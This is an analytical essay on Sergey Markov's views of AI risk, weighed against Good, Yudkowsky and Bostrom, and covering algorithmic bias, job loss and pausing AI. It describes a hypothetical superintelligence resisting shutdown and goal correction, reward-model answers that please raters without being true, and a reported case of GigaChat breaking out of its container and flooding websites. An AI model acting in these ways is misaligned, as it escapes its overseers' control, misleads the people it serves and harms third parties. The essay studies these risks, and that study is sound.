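# Sergey Markov on AI alignment and existential risk in "Okhota na elektroovets"

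## Superintelligence and alignment from Good to Yudkowsky, and Markov's answer

Sergey Markov directs the development of AI technology at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and wrote "Okhota na elektroovets" ("The Hunt for Electric Sheep"), a Russian-language history of artificial intelligence. The views of his discussed below come from a 2025 interview and a 2026 magazine column, and the book may put them differently. Much of what he says about advanced AI is a reply to an argument that is several decades older.

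### The argument from 1965 to 2014

The worry that people could lose control of a machine because it had become too clever goes back at least to I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", Good imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" (quoted in Fourmilab's *Reading List*, 2017). Those would design better ones again, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He left open how to make it docile, and most of the later argument is about this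 condition.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took it up in a chapter for a 2008 volume on global catastrophes. In the draft, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) began by writing that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. The main misunderstanding he had in mind is picturing an AI as a kind of person with human motives. Evolution gave humans their motives, but a machine gets its goals from its makers, who may fail to give it the ones they intended. In one of his examples, the makers train a system on pictures of smiling people, hoping that it will learn to value human happiness. The pictures fit the goal "make people happy", but they fit "produce things shaped like smiles" just as well, and a powerful system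 that had learned the second goal might fill space with microscopic smiley faces. Nobody would have noticed the difference during training, while the system was still weak.

The same chapter uses a nuclear chain reaction to show how an intelligence explosion could start without warning. In Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron released by fission led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, it would have died out. Yudkowsky asked his readers to replace "neutron" with "self-improvement". If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further ones, a single improvement sets off about 1,700 in all and the chain stops. At 1.0006, the chain can continue until some outside resource runs out, though from a distance the two AIs would look nearly identical.

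Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, developed these ideas into a book-length argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). The third chapter, *Типы сверхразума* ("Types of Superintelligence") in the Russian edition, describes three types: a mind like a human one but much faster, a large number of minds organised well enough to outperform any existing group, and a mind whose thinking is qualitatively better than a human's. Bostrom treats the three as equivalent in practice, since any of them could in time build the others. He also argues that even improved brains cannot keep up with machines. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor of the time ran at two billion cycles a second.

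Bostrom needs two further claims to show that such a machine would be dangerous. The first, which he named the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and this skill does not determine the final goal. People often object that a truly intelligent being would see that its goal was stupid or wicked. Bostrom replies that it might see this and still not act on it, because knowing what humans value is different from being built to pursue it.

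The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful. Bostrom's examples are staying in existence, keeping one's goal unchanged, becoming smarter, getting better technology and acquiring resources.

His paperclip example combines the two. Suppose a factory gives a superintelligent system the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. By orthogonality, its intelligence doesn't rule that goal out. The system would make fewer paperclips if somebody switched it off or rewrote its goal, so it prefers plans in which nobody can. Better algorithms and machinery mean more paperclips, so it works on those first. Then it needs matter, and the factory's stock of wire is a very small part of the matter available, so it converts the Earth and then whatever else it can reach. It does all this without ill will toward anyone. As Yudkowsky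 put it, "You are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

Asking for exactly a million paperclips, an obvious fix that Bostrom considers, doesn't solve the problem, because a careful reasoner is never quite certain that it has finished. It may have miscounted, or its sensors may be faulty. If its only goal is to have made a million paperclips, it will use any amount of equipment to raise its confidence from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. The fix has to put a value on everything else that people care about, and this is the hard part of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend and value.

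Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, reviewed Bostrom's book in a journal of futures studies. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), he found some sections weaker than others but thought Bostrom had refuted the view that one can simply ignore the subject. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepted the logic but objected to the tone. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), he complained that Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a terrible outcome is possible and then talk as if they had shown it to be likely. He added that the paperclip machine is a problem for one design, a system that maximises a reward, and that intelligence need not work that way.

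Goertzel has a point about the orthogonality thesis, which is only the claim that bad goals are possible. The argument for AI risk depends more on instrumental convergence, which assumes that a system pursues some goal hard, over a long horizon, with few competing considerations. Whether the AI systems people build will fit that description depends partly on how they are trained, and nobody can settle it from the definition of intelligence.

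### Markov on the intelligence explosion

Markov, who earlier wrote the chess program SmarThink, answered a small part of this argument in *Эпоха разумных систем* (2025) ("The Age of Intelligent Systems"), his interview with the Belarusian magazine *Nauka i innovatsii*. He regards the popular fears with "great irony" and groups the intelligence explosion with the plot of *The Terminator*. He says there are objective reasons to think that such forecasts will not come true, but that this does not excuse treating them lightly or letting things take their own course. Later he says more bluntly that the idea of models learning to improve themselves and break away cannot be realised, again for objective reasons, and calls it slightly unscientific fiction.

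He never lists his reasons, but the blunter remark comes at the end of a long answer about what limits the growth of AI models, so those limits are probably the reasons. They are physical, mathematical and practical, and they differ considerably in strength.

Markov gives most weight to the physical limits, which he says nobody could get past without revising all of physics. He names Bremermann's limit, in its modern form as the Margolus–Levitin theorem, and Landauer's principle. The theorem limits how fast any physical system can compute. A system with energy E can pass through at most 4E/h distinguishable states a second, where h is Planck's constant. For a kilogram of matter, counting all its mass as energy, the maximum is about 5 × 10^50 states a second. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room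 temperature, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

These limits do rule out intelligence that grows forever, but they allow far more computation than a human brain seems to need. Markov mentions that the brain runs on 20 watts. At Landauer's minimum, that is enough for about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, judged that 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not enough to match what a brain does. Such estimates are rough, but even if every operation erased a thousand bits, an assumption that favours Markov, 20 watts could support the computation of about 7,000 brains. A one-gigawatt data centre at the same limit could support about 350 billion.

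Engineers will not get near those figures soon, and may never. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, uses roughly 200,000 times the minimum energy for each operation, on the same generous assumption. But Good's argument requires only a machine that far outdoes people, not infinite intelligence, and physics leaves enormous room between people and the physical limit. The limit also does not determine how fast machines could approach it.

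Algorithmic complexity is next on his list. In the same interview, Markov uses the term to mean how the computation a problem requires grows with the size of its input, and in that sense there is a decent argument here. If the work doubles with every item added to a problem, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items in the same time. Many planning and design problems seem to be of this kind, and self-improvement doesn't change that.

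But people face the same problems and get by on good approximations, and a machine can beat them by approximating better. Chess, which Markov knows better than most, is an example. Nobody has solved it, and there are too many possible games to solve it by brute force, yet programs beat every living human player. Complexity would keep a superintelligence from being omniscient, but Markov needs a much stronger conclusion.

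The remaining obstacles Markov raises are practical. The stock of digitised data grows more slowly than computing power, so developers may soon run short of training material. Nor can anyone expand electricity supply as fast as the computing budgets for large models have been growing. But he calls the energy problem an engineering one that people will probably overcome in time, and he offers several remedies for the data problem, including synthetic data, better ordering of the training material and systems of several cooperating models. He also thinks that the gains from simply adding data and computing power will gradually shrink, but that models will keep getting better.

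Markov's best argument is that the gains shrink, and here, somewhat surprisingly, he and Yudkowsky are discussing the same issue. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky granted that hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's thesis formally. He named the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional intelligence a system gets by using the intelligence it already has to improve itself.

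A toy model shows how much depends on the returns to improvement. Let the speed of improvement be proportional to I^p, where I is the system's current ability and p stands for the returns. Say the first doubling of ability takes a year. If p is 1, every doubling takes a year, and ten take ten years. If p is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, and ten take roughly 75 years. If p is 1.5, each takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, ten take three years and four months, and ability in the model becomes infinite a few weeks later. Markov's physical limits would prevent that, but they would take effect far too late to reassure anyone. His case therefore depends on p being low. He may well be right that it is, but the laws of physics do not settle the question, and his reasons are not strong enough to justify the word "unrealisable".

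Some of his colleagues sound less sure. A month before the interview, the AI Alliance, an international association of AI organisations to which Sberbank belongs, published *Горизонты искусственного интеллекта* (2025) ("Horizons of Artificial Intelligence"), a forecast by more than 270 researchers from 36 countries. Its chapter on algorithms lists systems that improve themselves without constant human supervision among the main drivers of the field. It describes language models that propose and assess new neural network designs, and it raises the possibility of a "chain reaction" in which AI speeds up science and technology. Markov is one of the many listed authors, but the special thanks for work on this chapter go to three other people, so it is poor evidence of his own views. It does show that the first half of the scenario he dismisses, models helping to improve models, was an ordinary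 part of research planning in his professional circle.

Even clear proof that AI was doing much of a laboratory's research would not settle whether Markov or Good is right. If each further gain is harder to find than the last, a laboratory could need more and more help from AI just to keep its pace. Its results would then improve at a steady rate while AI did a growing share of the work. That would mean the returns had so far been too low for an intelligence explosion, but it would not show how they would change once the work hardly needs people.

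If Markov is right that there will be no intelligence explosion, Good's part of the older argument fails, and so does the picture of a single machine overtaking everyone in a matter of weeks. Bostrom's two claims about goals are unaffected, because neither depends on speed. A system that reached superhuman ability over thirty years with the wrong goal would have the same reasons to resist correction as one that got there in a month. Slower progress would give people time to notice and fix mistakes in weaker systems. That time would be very valuable, but they would have to use it for alignment, on which Markov has less to offer.

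### Photoshop, pencils and agents

In the 2025 interview, Zhanna Komarova, who conducted it, asks Markov whose "moral map" people will use to align AI if they do not agree on what is good, just or true. She calls this one of the central problems. Markov replies that many proposals for regulating the field are naive because their proponents do not understand how the technology works. He says that if Photoshop's creators had been told to make it impossible to draw anything illegal or offensive, there would have been no Photoshop. Anyone can draw the same picture with a pencil on paper or with paint on a fence, he adds, and he asks whether pencils should be restricted too. He ends the interview by saying that a hammer can build a house or break a skull, and that what people do with technology depends on people alone.

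This is a sensible point about misuse, meaning harm that people cause deliberately with AI. Markov's own teams at Sberbank build image generators, and it would be very hard to guarantee that no user ever gets an offensive picture out of one. Even for misuse, though, Photoshop is a slightly poor example. Since 2003 it has contained code, added by Adobe at the request of central banks, that recognises many banknotes and blocks users from opening scans of them. Photoshop has remained in use, so a tool can evidently work with a narrow restriction, and Markov's argument applies only to sweeping ones.

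The larger difficulty is that Komarova asked what the system should aim at, and Markov answered by discussing what users might draw with a pencil. The comparison does not address her question, because a pencil has no aims that could be wrong, nobody trains it, and it does not choose the next line.

Language models do go through such training, and whoever trains them has to answer Komarova's question in practice, with or without a theory. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. The moral map is therefore that of the raters and whoever wrote their instructions. Yudkowsky's smiley-face problem also recurs in a milder form, because the training rewards a high predicted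 score, which an answer can earn by pleasing the rater without being true or good. The AI Alliance lists "alignment", in English, as the first research topic under safety, so the subject is familiar in Markov's circles.

Bostrom offered an answer of sorts to the question of whose values the system should follow. He proposed that designers give it a procedure for working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, instead of specifying the values directly. He took this idea largely from Yudkowsky. It is far from clear that such a procedure would arrive at one answer for everybody, or that anyone could build it. But the proposal does try to solve the problem, which the pencil comparison avoids.

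Markov's own account of recent systems makes the comparison harder to maintain. Earlier in the interview he explains that a plain generator produces its picture or text in one go, while an agent works through many steps towards a goal. It builds chains of reasoning, keeps a long-term memory, issues commands, calls on outside tools and interacts with other systems. The user supplies the goal and the agent supplies most of the steps, and Bostrom located the danger in those steps. For example, someone who asks an agent to cut a company's costs has not said which costs to cut, and has probably not thought of every cut the agent might find.

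Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board, offers a different reassurance on the AI Alliance's page *Alexander Vedyakhin*. He says current models cannot set their own goals, and the alliance's members therefore speak of "controlled autonomy". The paperclip machine did not set its own goal either. Its owners did, and everything that went wrong followed from how the machine pursued it. The same page reports that at the end of 2025 Sberbank issued its first loan to a corporate client with no employee involved between application and decision. The bank still has to be sure that such a system is pursuing the right goal, even if the system does not choose it.

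## Faulty decisions, discrimination and lost jobs

Markov takes the danger of organisations letting algorithms make decisions about people more seriously than that of a runaway machine. A lending system, for instance, can harm people even when its goal is exactly the one its owners intended. In the 2025 interview with *Nauka i innovatsii*, he says that AI carries objective risks, but in quite a different area from the one the public worries about. His examples are a face recognition system that works badly for some groups, a British accounting system that made honest people look like thieves, and a bank that refuses a loan over a typing error.

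### Face recognition and the Post Office

The face recognition example comes from Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. With Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, she tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and they published the results in *Gender Shades* (2018). The existing test sets consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, so they built a new one from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. They labelled each face on a six-step scale of skin type that dermatologists use, and split the scale into a lighter and a darker half. The programs guessed wrong at these rates:

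| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Markov writes that the models did worse on dark faces than on light ones, and worse on women than on men. This is correct but omits the main finding, that the programs did especially badly on darker women. Face++ was very slightly more accurate on darker men than on lighter men, but it got a third of the darker women wrong.

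He attributes the gap to unbalanced training data. That is probably most of the explanation, but the study could not show it because the companies had not published their training data. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found better evidence in August 2018, when they retested the same companies' systems. Microsoft, which said it had broadened its training data, had cut its error rate on darker-skinned women to 1.5%, while IBM's was still 17%.

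Markov then imagines such a system at an airport or in a machine that issues loans, where a large group of people would keep running into refusals and would spend more time and effort on the same services. But Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs that guess sex, and an airport gate has to do something else, namely check whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms for recognising individuals in 2019. Wrongful rejections, the error in Markov's scenario, usually differed between groups by less than a factor of three. Wrongful matches often differed by a factor of ten to a hundred, and were commonest for people of African and East Asian descent. (Several programs from China did well on East Asian faces, which fits Markov's explanation.)

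A false match is probably a bigger danger than a slow queue. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop he had not been in, after a program matched his driving licence photograph to a poor image from the shop's camera.

The British case did far more damage, and it involved no AI. Horizon was accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. It sometimes showed money missing when none was. As Markov says, the subpostmasters who ran the branches had to cover these shortfalls with their own money. The Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

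In 2019 the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, reported in July 2025 that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that this version could produce false figures. Meanwhile, the organisation kept insisting that it was accurate. Markov mentions one confirmed suicide, but the inquiry thought that at least thirteen people might have killed themselves because of how the Post Office had treated them.

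For Markov, the case shows how long an organisation can refuse to let anyone check its software. It also undermines his later comparison between banks and courts. He says a bank's refusal can affect someone's life as much as a court's verdict, but in court people can at least see the evidence, get a lawyer and argue back. The subpostmasters had these rights on paper, but from 2000 English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it was not. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence, including Fujitsu's log of known errors. Seema Misra's lawyers asked repeatedly for more Horizon data before her trial in 2010, after which she went to prison while pregnant.

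### The refused loan and the right to appeal

In Markov's third case, a hypothetical one, a bank turns a customer down because someone entered his date of birth wrongly. Suppose a man born in 1976 applies in 2026 for a twenty-year loan, and a clerk types 1967. The bank requires borrowers to repay by the age of 75. He would be 70 when the loan ends, but the system calculates 79 and rejects the application. Nobody at the bank notices a fault, because the program applied the rule correctly to the date on file.

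The customer sees only the refusal. He suspects the cause is his credit history, orders a copy from the credit bureau and finds no errors, because the mistake is in the bank's own records. When he applies again, the bank fills in the form from his saved profile and refuses him again. According to Markov, commercial secrecy prevents him from finding out how the system reached its answer or checking that it works. Markov adds that there are no "digital lawyers" yet, and no organisations or platforms that defend people against such errors.

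Markov works for a bank that now makes some lending decisions without involving any employee, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate here. But there is more law on the subject than he suggests. Since 2018 the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has let people see the data a company holds on them and have mistakes corrected. If a machine alone makes a decision as serious as refusing credit, they can also contest it and demand that a human review it.

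Commercial secrecy became a weaker defence in February 2025, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman had a right to an intelligible explanation of how an automated credit check had used her data. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract for ten euros a month because of the check. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much of it the customer sees. Some organisations also help, including noyb in Vienna, which has brought complaints against credit agencies.

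Even Russian law gives Markov's customer some protection. Under Article 16 of the 2006 personal data law, an organisation that leaves such a decision entirely to a machine must explain the procedure, accept objections and answer them within thirty days. However, the Russian law on consumer credit generally lets a lender refuse without giving a reason. The customer can therefore object, but he has no specific error to point to, and he wouldn't think to check his recorded birth date unless he already suspected it was wrong. In practice, Markov is mostly right about him. American lenders have to give the main reasons for a refusal, at least on request, and that would help this customer more than information about the algorithm.

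Markov himself proposes transparent algorithms, checks on the data, a system for appealing algorithms' decisions, and criteria that rule out any possibility of error wherever AI is used. He cites transport as a model because software that controls vehicles has to go through a serious certification procedure.

Even with perfect data, a bank that uses a model to predict who will repay will turn away some people who would have repaid. Transparency would do less than it seems to, because the bank could publish every line of its program and the customer would still not learn that his file contains the wrong year. The bank could catch that mistake for almost nothing by sending him the data it used along with the refusal. Of everything on Markov's list, this kind of data check would probably do the most good for the least money.

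Appeals work for errors that people can recognise in their own case. They help little with the problem Buolamwini found, because a woman rejected by a gate can't tell that it rejects women like her more often than other people. To find that bias, someone has to test the system on many faces from each group, as Buolamwini did from outside the companies. Markov does not ask for such tests in the interview, though certification could include them.

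### Jobs

Markov thinks the public's fear of unemployment is greatly exaggerated. He explained why in a July 2026 column for the Russian magazine *Expert*, *Грозит ли ИИ горем от ума* ("Does AI Threaten Us with Woe from Wit?"). His main example is his own trade, programming. In the late 1940s the world had about a hundred programmers, who punched holes in cards. A programmer today does the work of about a hundred of them, yet the number of programmers has grown by orders of magnitude.

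Markov calls this the Jevons paradox, after the English economist who noticed in 1865 that Britain was burning more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. When people learn to use a resource more efficiently, they may use more of it. He expects AI to make new products and industries possible, as computers did with video games, an industry that employs accountants and designers as well as programmers.

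Markov leaves out that the paradox holds only if sales grow by a larger factor than the labour per product falls. Suppose a new tool cuts the labour needed to make a product to a quarter, and the price falls by the same proportion. The industry then needs twice as many hours of work if customers buy eight times as much, but half as many if they buy only twice as much. Demand for software has grown enormously as software got cheaper, but demand for food has not, which is a large part of why so few people in rich countries still farm. Markov himself helped to automate part of the work of Sberbank's call centres, and few customers will call their bank many times more often because calls have become cheaper.

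People also have to keep doing some of the work. American haulage and farming grew hugely in the twentieth century, but lorries and tractors replaced draught animals, and the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Markov told *Nauka i innovatsii* that people will stay in production to set the tasks, supervise the systems and correct the plans. He may be right, but his evidence is that art survived the compass and the camera, and neither of those could take over the planning.

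He is more cautious about individual workers, and concedes in the *Expert* column that the new jobs often don't suit the people who lost the old ones. He gives the example of weavers who had spent half their lives learning to make patterned cloth when the Jacquard loom began making it from punched cards. He writes that Sberbank retrains its staff and moves them to other posts, but that many companies cannot do this and will more likely dismiss people.

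Evidence from 2025 mostly supports Markov on mass unemployment. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI to official records, and found no measurable effect of chatbots on pay or hours.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported from American payroll records that since late 2022 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. AI may not be the whole cause, because the technology industry was also recovering from a hiring boom, though the researchers tried to account for troubles at particular firms.

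If the pattern is real, it is a problem for Markov's remedy of retraining, because a company can retrain a weaver or a call-centre operator but not people it never hired. The Danish data end in 2024 and the American data in mid-2025, so neither dataset is much evidence about the effects of the agents he describes.

There is less evidence for Russia. Rostislav Kapelyushnikov, an economist at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, scored narrowly defined occupations for their risk from AI in *Риски внедрения искусственного интеллекта для занятости в России* (2026) ("Risks of Adopting Artificial Intelligence for Employment in Russia"). He presents this as the first estimate of its kind in Russian research. Such scores indicate where AI could affect work, but not whether employers will cut jobs.

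Alexander Isakov, who heads Sberbank's centre for macroeconomic research, does not expect AI to raise Russian unemployment in the long term, RT reported in June 2026. Unemployment was a little over 2% in 2025 and employers were short of workers, so early job losses from AI would be hard to see. Vesti reported in September 2026 that about 200,000 people work in Sberbank's network, and that the bank's chief executive, Herman Gref, is still looking for new lines of business to employ those whose work AI may change or reduce.

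### Present harms and existential risk

Markov complains that the public is looking in the wrong place, which suggests that fear of a superintelligence draws attention away from people like the subpostmasters. Attention certainly mattered to them. *Computer Weekly* reported on their cases in 2009 and the High Court ruled on Horizon in 2019, but Parliament quashed the convictions en masse only in May 2024, less than five months after ITV broadcast a drama about the affair. For most of that time, though, their cases competed for attention with everything else in the news, and hardly with fears about AI.

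Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. The headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and they were still more concerned about the immediate harms. The experiments measured opinions just after reading, so they don't show how newspapers or ministries divide their time. Work on the two kinds of risk can still compete for the same budget, since an institute that spends the year testing models for dangerous capabilities can't spend it testing credit systems.

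But a dispute over budgets doesn't show how large either danger is. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future, and faulty credit decisions don't make it smaller. Markov dismisses the runaway scenario because he doubts that an intelligence explosion would occur, and his three cases don't support that doubt.

If anything, the Horizon affair should make Markov less relaxed about loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Horizon pursued no goal and did not resist correction. The Post Office could have stopped using Horizon's figures in court at any time, and Fujitsu's engineers had a list of the bugs. It still took about twenty years to establish publicly that the software was at fault, because the Post Office depended on it and kept defending it. An organisation could well defend a far more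 capable system with a badly chosen goal in the same way.

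## Dangerous technologies and the cost of slowing AI

Markov wants stricter checks on systems that make decisions about people, but he opposes slowing AI overall. Sberbank sells AI and would lose from a slowdown, but the argument he gives in the 2025 interview is about existential risk and deserves an answer on its merits.

### From gunpowder to "collective lobotomy"

Markov's argument starts in the nineteenth century, when anyone who wanted to do irreparable damage to humanity or the biosphere lacked the tools. Even blowing up all the gunpowder in existence would probably not have caused a global catastrophe. In the middle of the twentieth century, nuclear technology brought the world closer to an apocalypse. People then created a complex system of checks, controls and safety rules that made its dangerous use less likely. In this century, biotechnology has added a second means of mass destruction.

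Meanwhile, people have hardly changed. Markov doubts that natural selection is making them any cleverer, and even if it is, evolution can't keep up with technology. Culture and institutions can partly close the gap between humanity's power and its ability to manage that power, but only with technical help. He sees AI as that help because its purpose is to multiply people's intellectual abilities. The mathematician Alexei Semenov makes a similar argument in *Искусственный интеллект в обществе* ("Artificial Intelligence in Society", 2023), which treats revolutions in information technology as extensions of the human personality.

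Markov says risk management has to consider every possible scenario. He complains that people often talk about AI getting out of control, but nobody talks about what might happen if society deliberately slowed it down. He thinks humanity could perform a "collective lobotomy" on itself and then perish in one of many possible catastrophes because it was intellectually disarmed. He compares stopping scientific and technical progress to braking sharply at enormous speed. He wants "balanced" development instead, which he believes is impossible without AI.

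Markov is wrong that nobody discusses what is lost by delaying technology. Bostrom did so in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". He estimated how many people an advanced civilisation could support and found that even a short delay would be an enormous loss. But he concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than about speed, because extinction would eliminate the future that a delay would only postpone. By his figures, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

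Markov is right, though, that slowing a useful technology can kill people. Nuclear power, which he doesn't mention, is probably the best example. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's closure of reactors after 2011 led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity and polluted the air. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the individual victims.

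### AI as a defence and as a weapon

The weak step in the argument is the claim that AI is "on our side". At the end of the same interview, Markov compares technology to a hammer, which is not on anybody's side. If people change little and a technology's effects depend entirely on its users, then a tool that makes everyone more capable will also help the few who want to do harm.

Suppose a thousand specialists could make a virus that causes a pandemic, and one person in a million would want to. Probably none of the specialists would want to. If AI gave ten million people the same ability, about ten of them would want to use it. Markov's premise about growing destructive power therefore counts against AI as well as for it.

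This is already a practical concern in computer security, especially for banks. According to an IMF analysis quoted by DebateUS, advanced models can greatly reduce the time and cost of finding and exploiting weaknesses. Financial firms share so much software and so many networks that one weakness could cause failures at many of them at once.

Defenders can use the same models to find security holes first, but they then have to patch every machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Defence is probably harder in biology. Moderna finalised the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of that time, so designing the vaccine faster would have saved very little. AI may speed up those steps too, but an attacker can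 release a virus without running any trials.

Markov's nuclear example also supports the case for controls better than it supports his own. The system he credits with lowering the danger consists largely of restrictions. Governments guard uranium and plutonium, international inspectors check civil plants, and treaties have limited tests and warheads. Spy satellites also helped, which supports his point that institutions need technical tools. But they were useful because they let each superpower count the other's missiles and check that it was complying with a restriction.

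Sberbank's Alexander Vedyakhin uses the comparison for the opposite purpose, as a reason for Russia to build more models. He told Fabrichnaya and Bryanski of Reuters that "a new 'nuclear club' is emerging globally" and that a country without its own large language model is outside it. The history of the original club is less encouraging, because in 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty to stop it growing. AI would be harder to contain in one respect, since anyone can copy a finished model, which is impossible with plutonium. But training the most powerful models takes large, conspicuous data centres, so governments could apply controls at that stage.

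Another Sberbank manager has given evidence that AI needs control even without hostile users. Anton Frolov, who runs the bank's generative AI division, told Vesti in October 2026 that talk of the danger of AI exceeding its tasks began as publicity for American companies. He then said that the bank's own GigaChat does this too, breaking out of the container that isolates it, downloading things from the internet that it shouldn't, and flooding websites with requests. Frolov considers this manageable and treats it like any other software defect. That policy is reasonable only as long as the developers notice the behaviour and can correct it.

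Markov's chief executive, Herman Gref, sounds less calm. In October 2026, the news agency Prime reported that Gref had called the pace of AI one of the biggest "challenges" and a cause for alarm. A month earlier, he had urged companies to start investing in AI before their competitors overtook them, according to Vesti. Many people in the industry hold both views, and competition makes it hard to act on their concern about the pace.

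Bostrom himself proposes what he calls differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up those that protect against it. With AI, this could mean spending more on vaccine design, software that finds and repairs security holes, and alignment, while holding back systems that could plan an attack or resist correction.

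Part of Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* is close to Markov's. He argues that, other things being equal, it would be better for superintelligence to arrive before other very dangerous technologies, because it could help people survive those technologies, but they would not help people survive superintelligence. He adds, however, that a later arrival would give people more time to solve the problem of controlling it. Using AI to defend against dangerous technologies also has a practical difficulty, because defense and attack require overlapping skills. A model that can design a vaccine has much of the knowledge an attacker needs, and a model that can find security holes can also exploit them. Developers can refuse certain requests or give the strongest versions only to vetted users, but they can't cleanly separate defensive knowledge from offensive knowledge.

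Markov does not discuss AI in weapons in the interview, which is a considerable gap in an argument about destructive power. An army's targeting system does what its makers intended when it kills people, but whether it makes humanity safer depends on whose army it is and what the other side builds in response.

### The request for a six-month pause

The best-known attempt to slow AI was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in March 2023. It asked all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so signatories (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*).

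Some critics thought the letter exaggerated what AI could do. Timnit Gebru complained that it cited her paper but claimed nearly the opposite, since the paper had warned against describing language models as rivals to human intelligence. Her co-author Emily Bender called the letter a mess full of hype, according to ForkLog.

Russian-speaking experts were mostly hostile too. In T-Invariant's *Letter from Billionaires*, Andrey Sebrant, a marketing director at the Russian technology company Yandex, suspected that Musk was protecting his business interests. The mathematician Elena Bunina expected a freeze to drive the work underground, where people would use it for harm. Her objection is more specific than Markov's, and it is a serious one for any ban that nobody can enforce.

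Markov doesn't mention the letter in the interview, but his warning about a collective lobotomy would presumably apply to it. That description seems far too strong for what the letter asked for. Laboratories could have kept using and improving every model they had, including GPT-4, and work on smaller systems for medicine or science could have continued.

Biologists had already tried a similar pause. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they understood the dangers. Researchers largely complied, met at Asilomar in California the following February, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The field kept advancing, and by 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria. But Berg's group faced far less financial pressure and competition. The AI letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but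 no laboratory paused. Max Tegmark, who organised it, blamed a "race to the bottom" when he spoke to The Guardian (2023).

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for *Time* that month he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted states to track every advanced chip sold and to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. He considered one exemption, for AI trained only on biology and not on text from the internet, but he was ready to drop it if it complicated matters.

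A rough calculation shows when Markov's objection would succeed against each demand. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, guessed in *The Precipice* (2020) that AI with the wrong goals has a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. His guesses for all other dangers add up to about 9%. If advanced AI would end those other dangers as soon as it arrived, an assumption that favours Markov, and their risk is spread evenly over the century, a six-month delay adds about 0.045 percentage points of risk. The pause is worth it if the extra time for safety work cuts the risk from AI from 10% to 9.95%, which seems a modest requirement.

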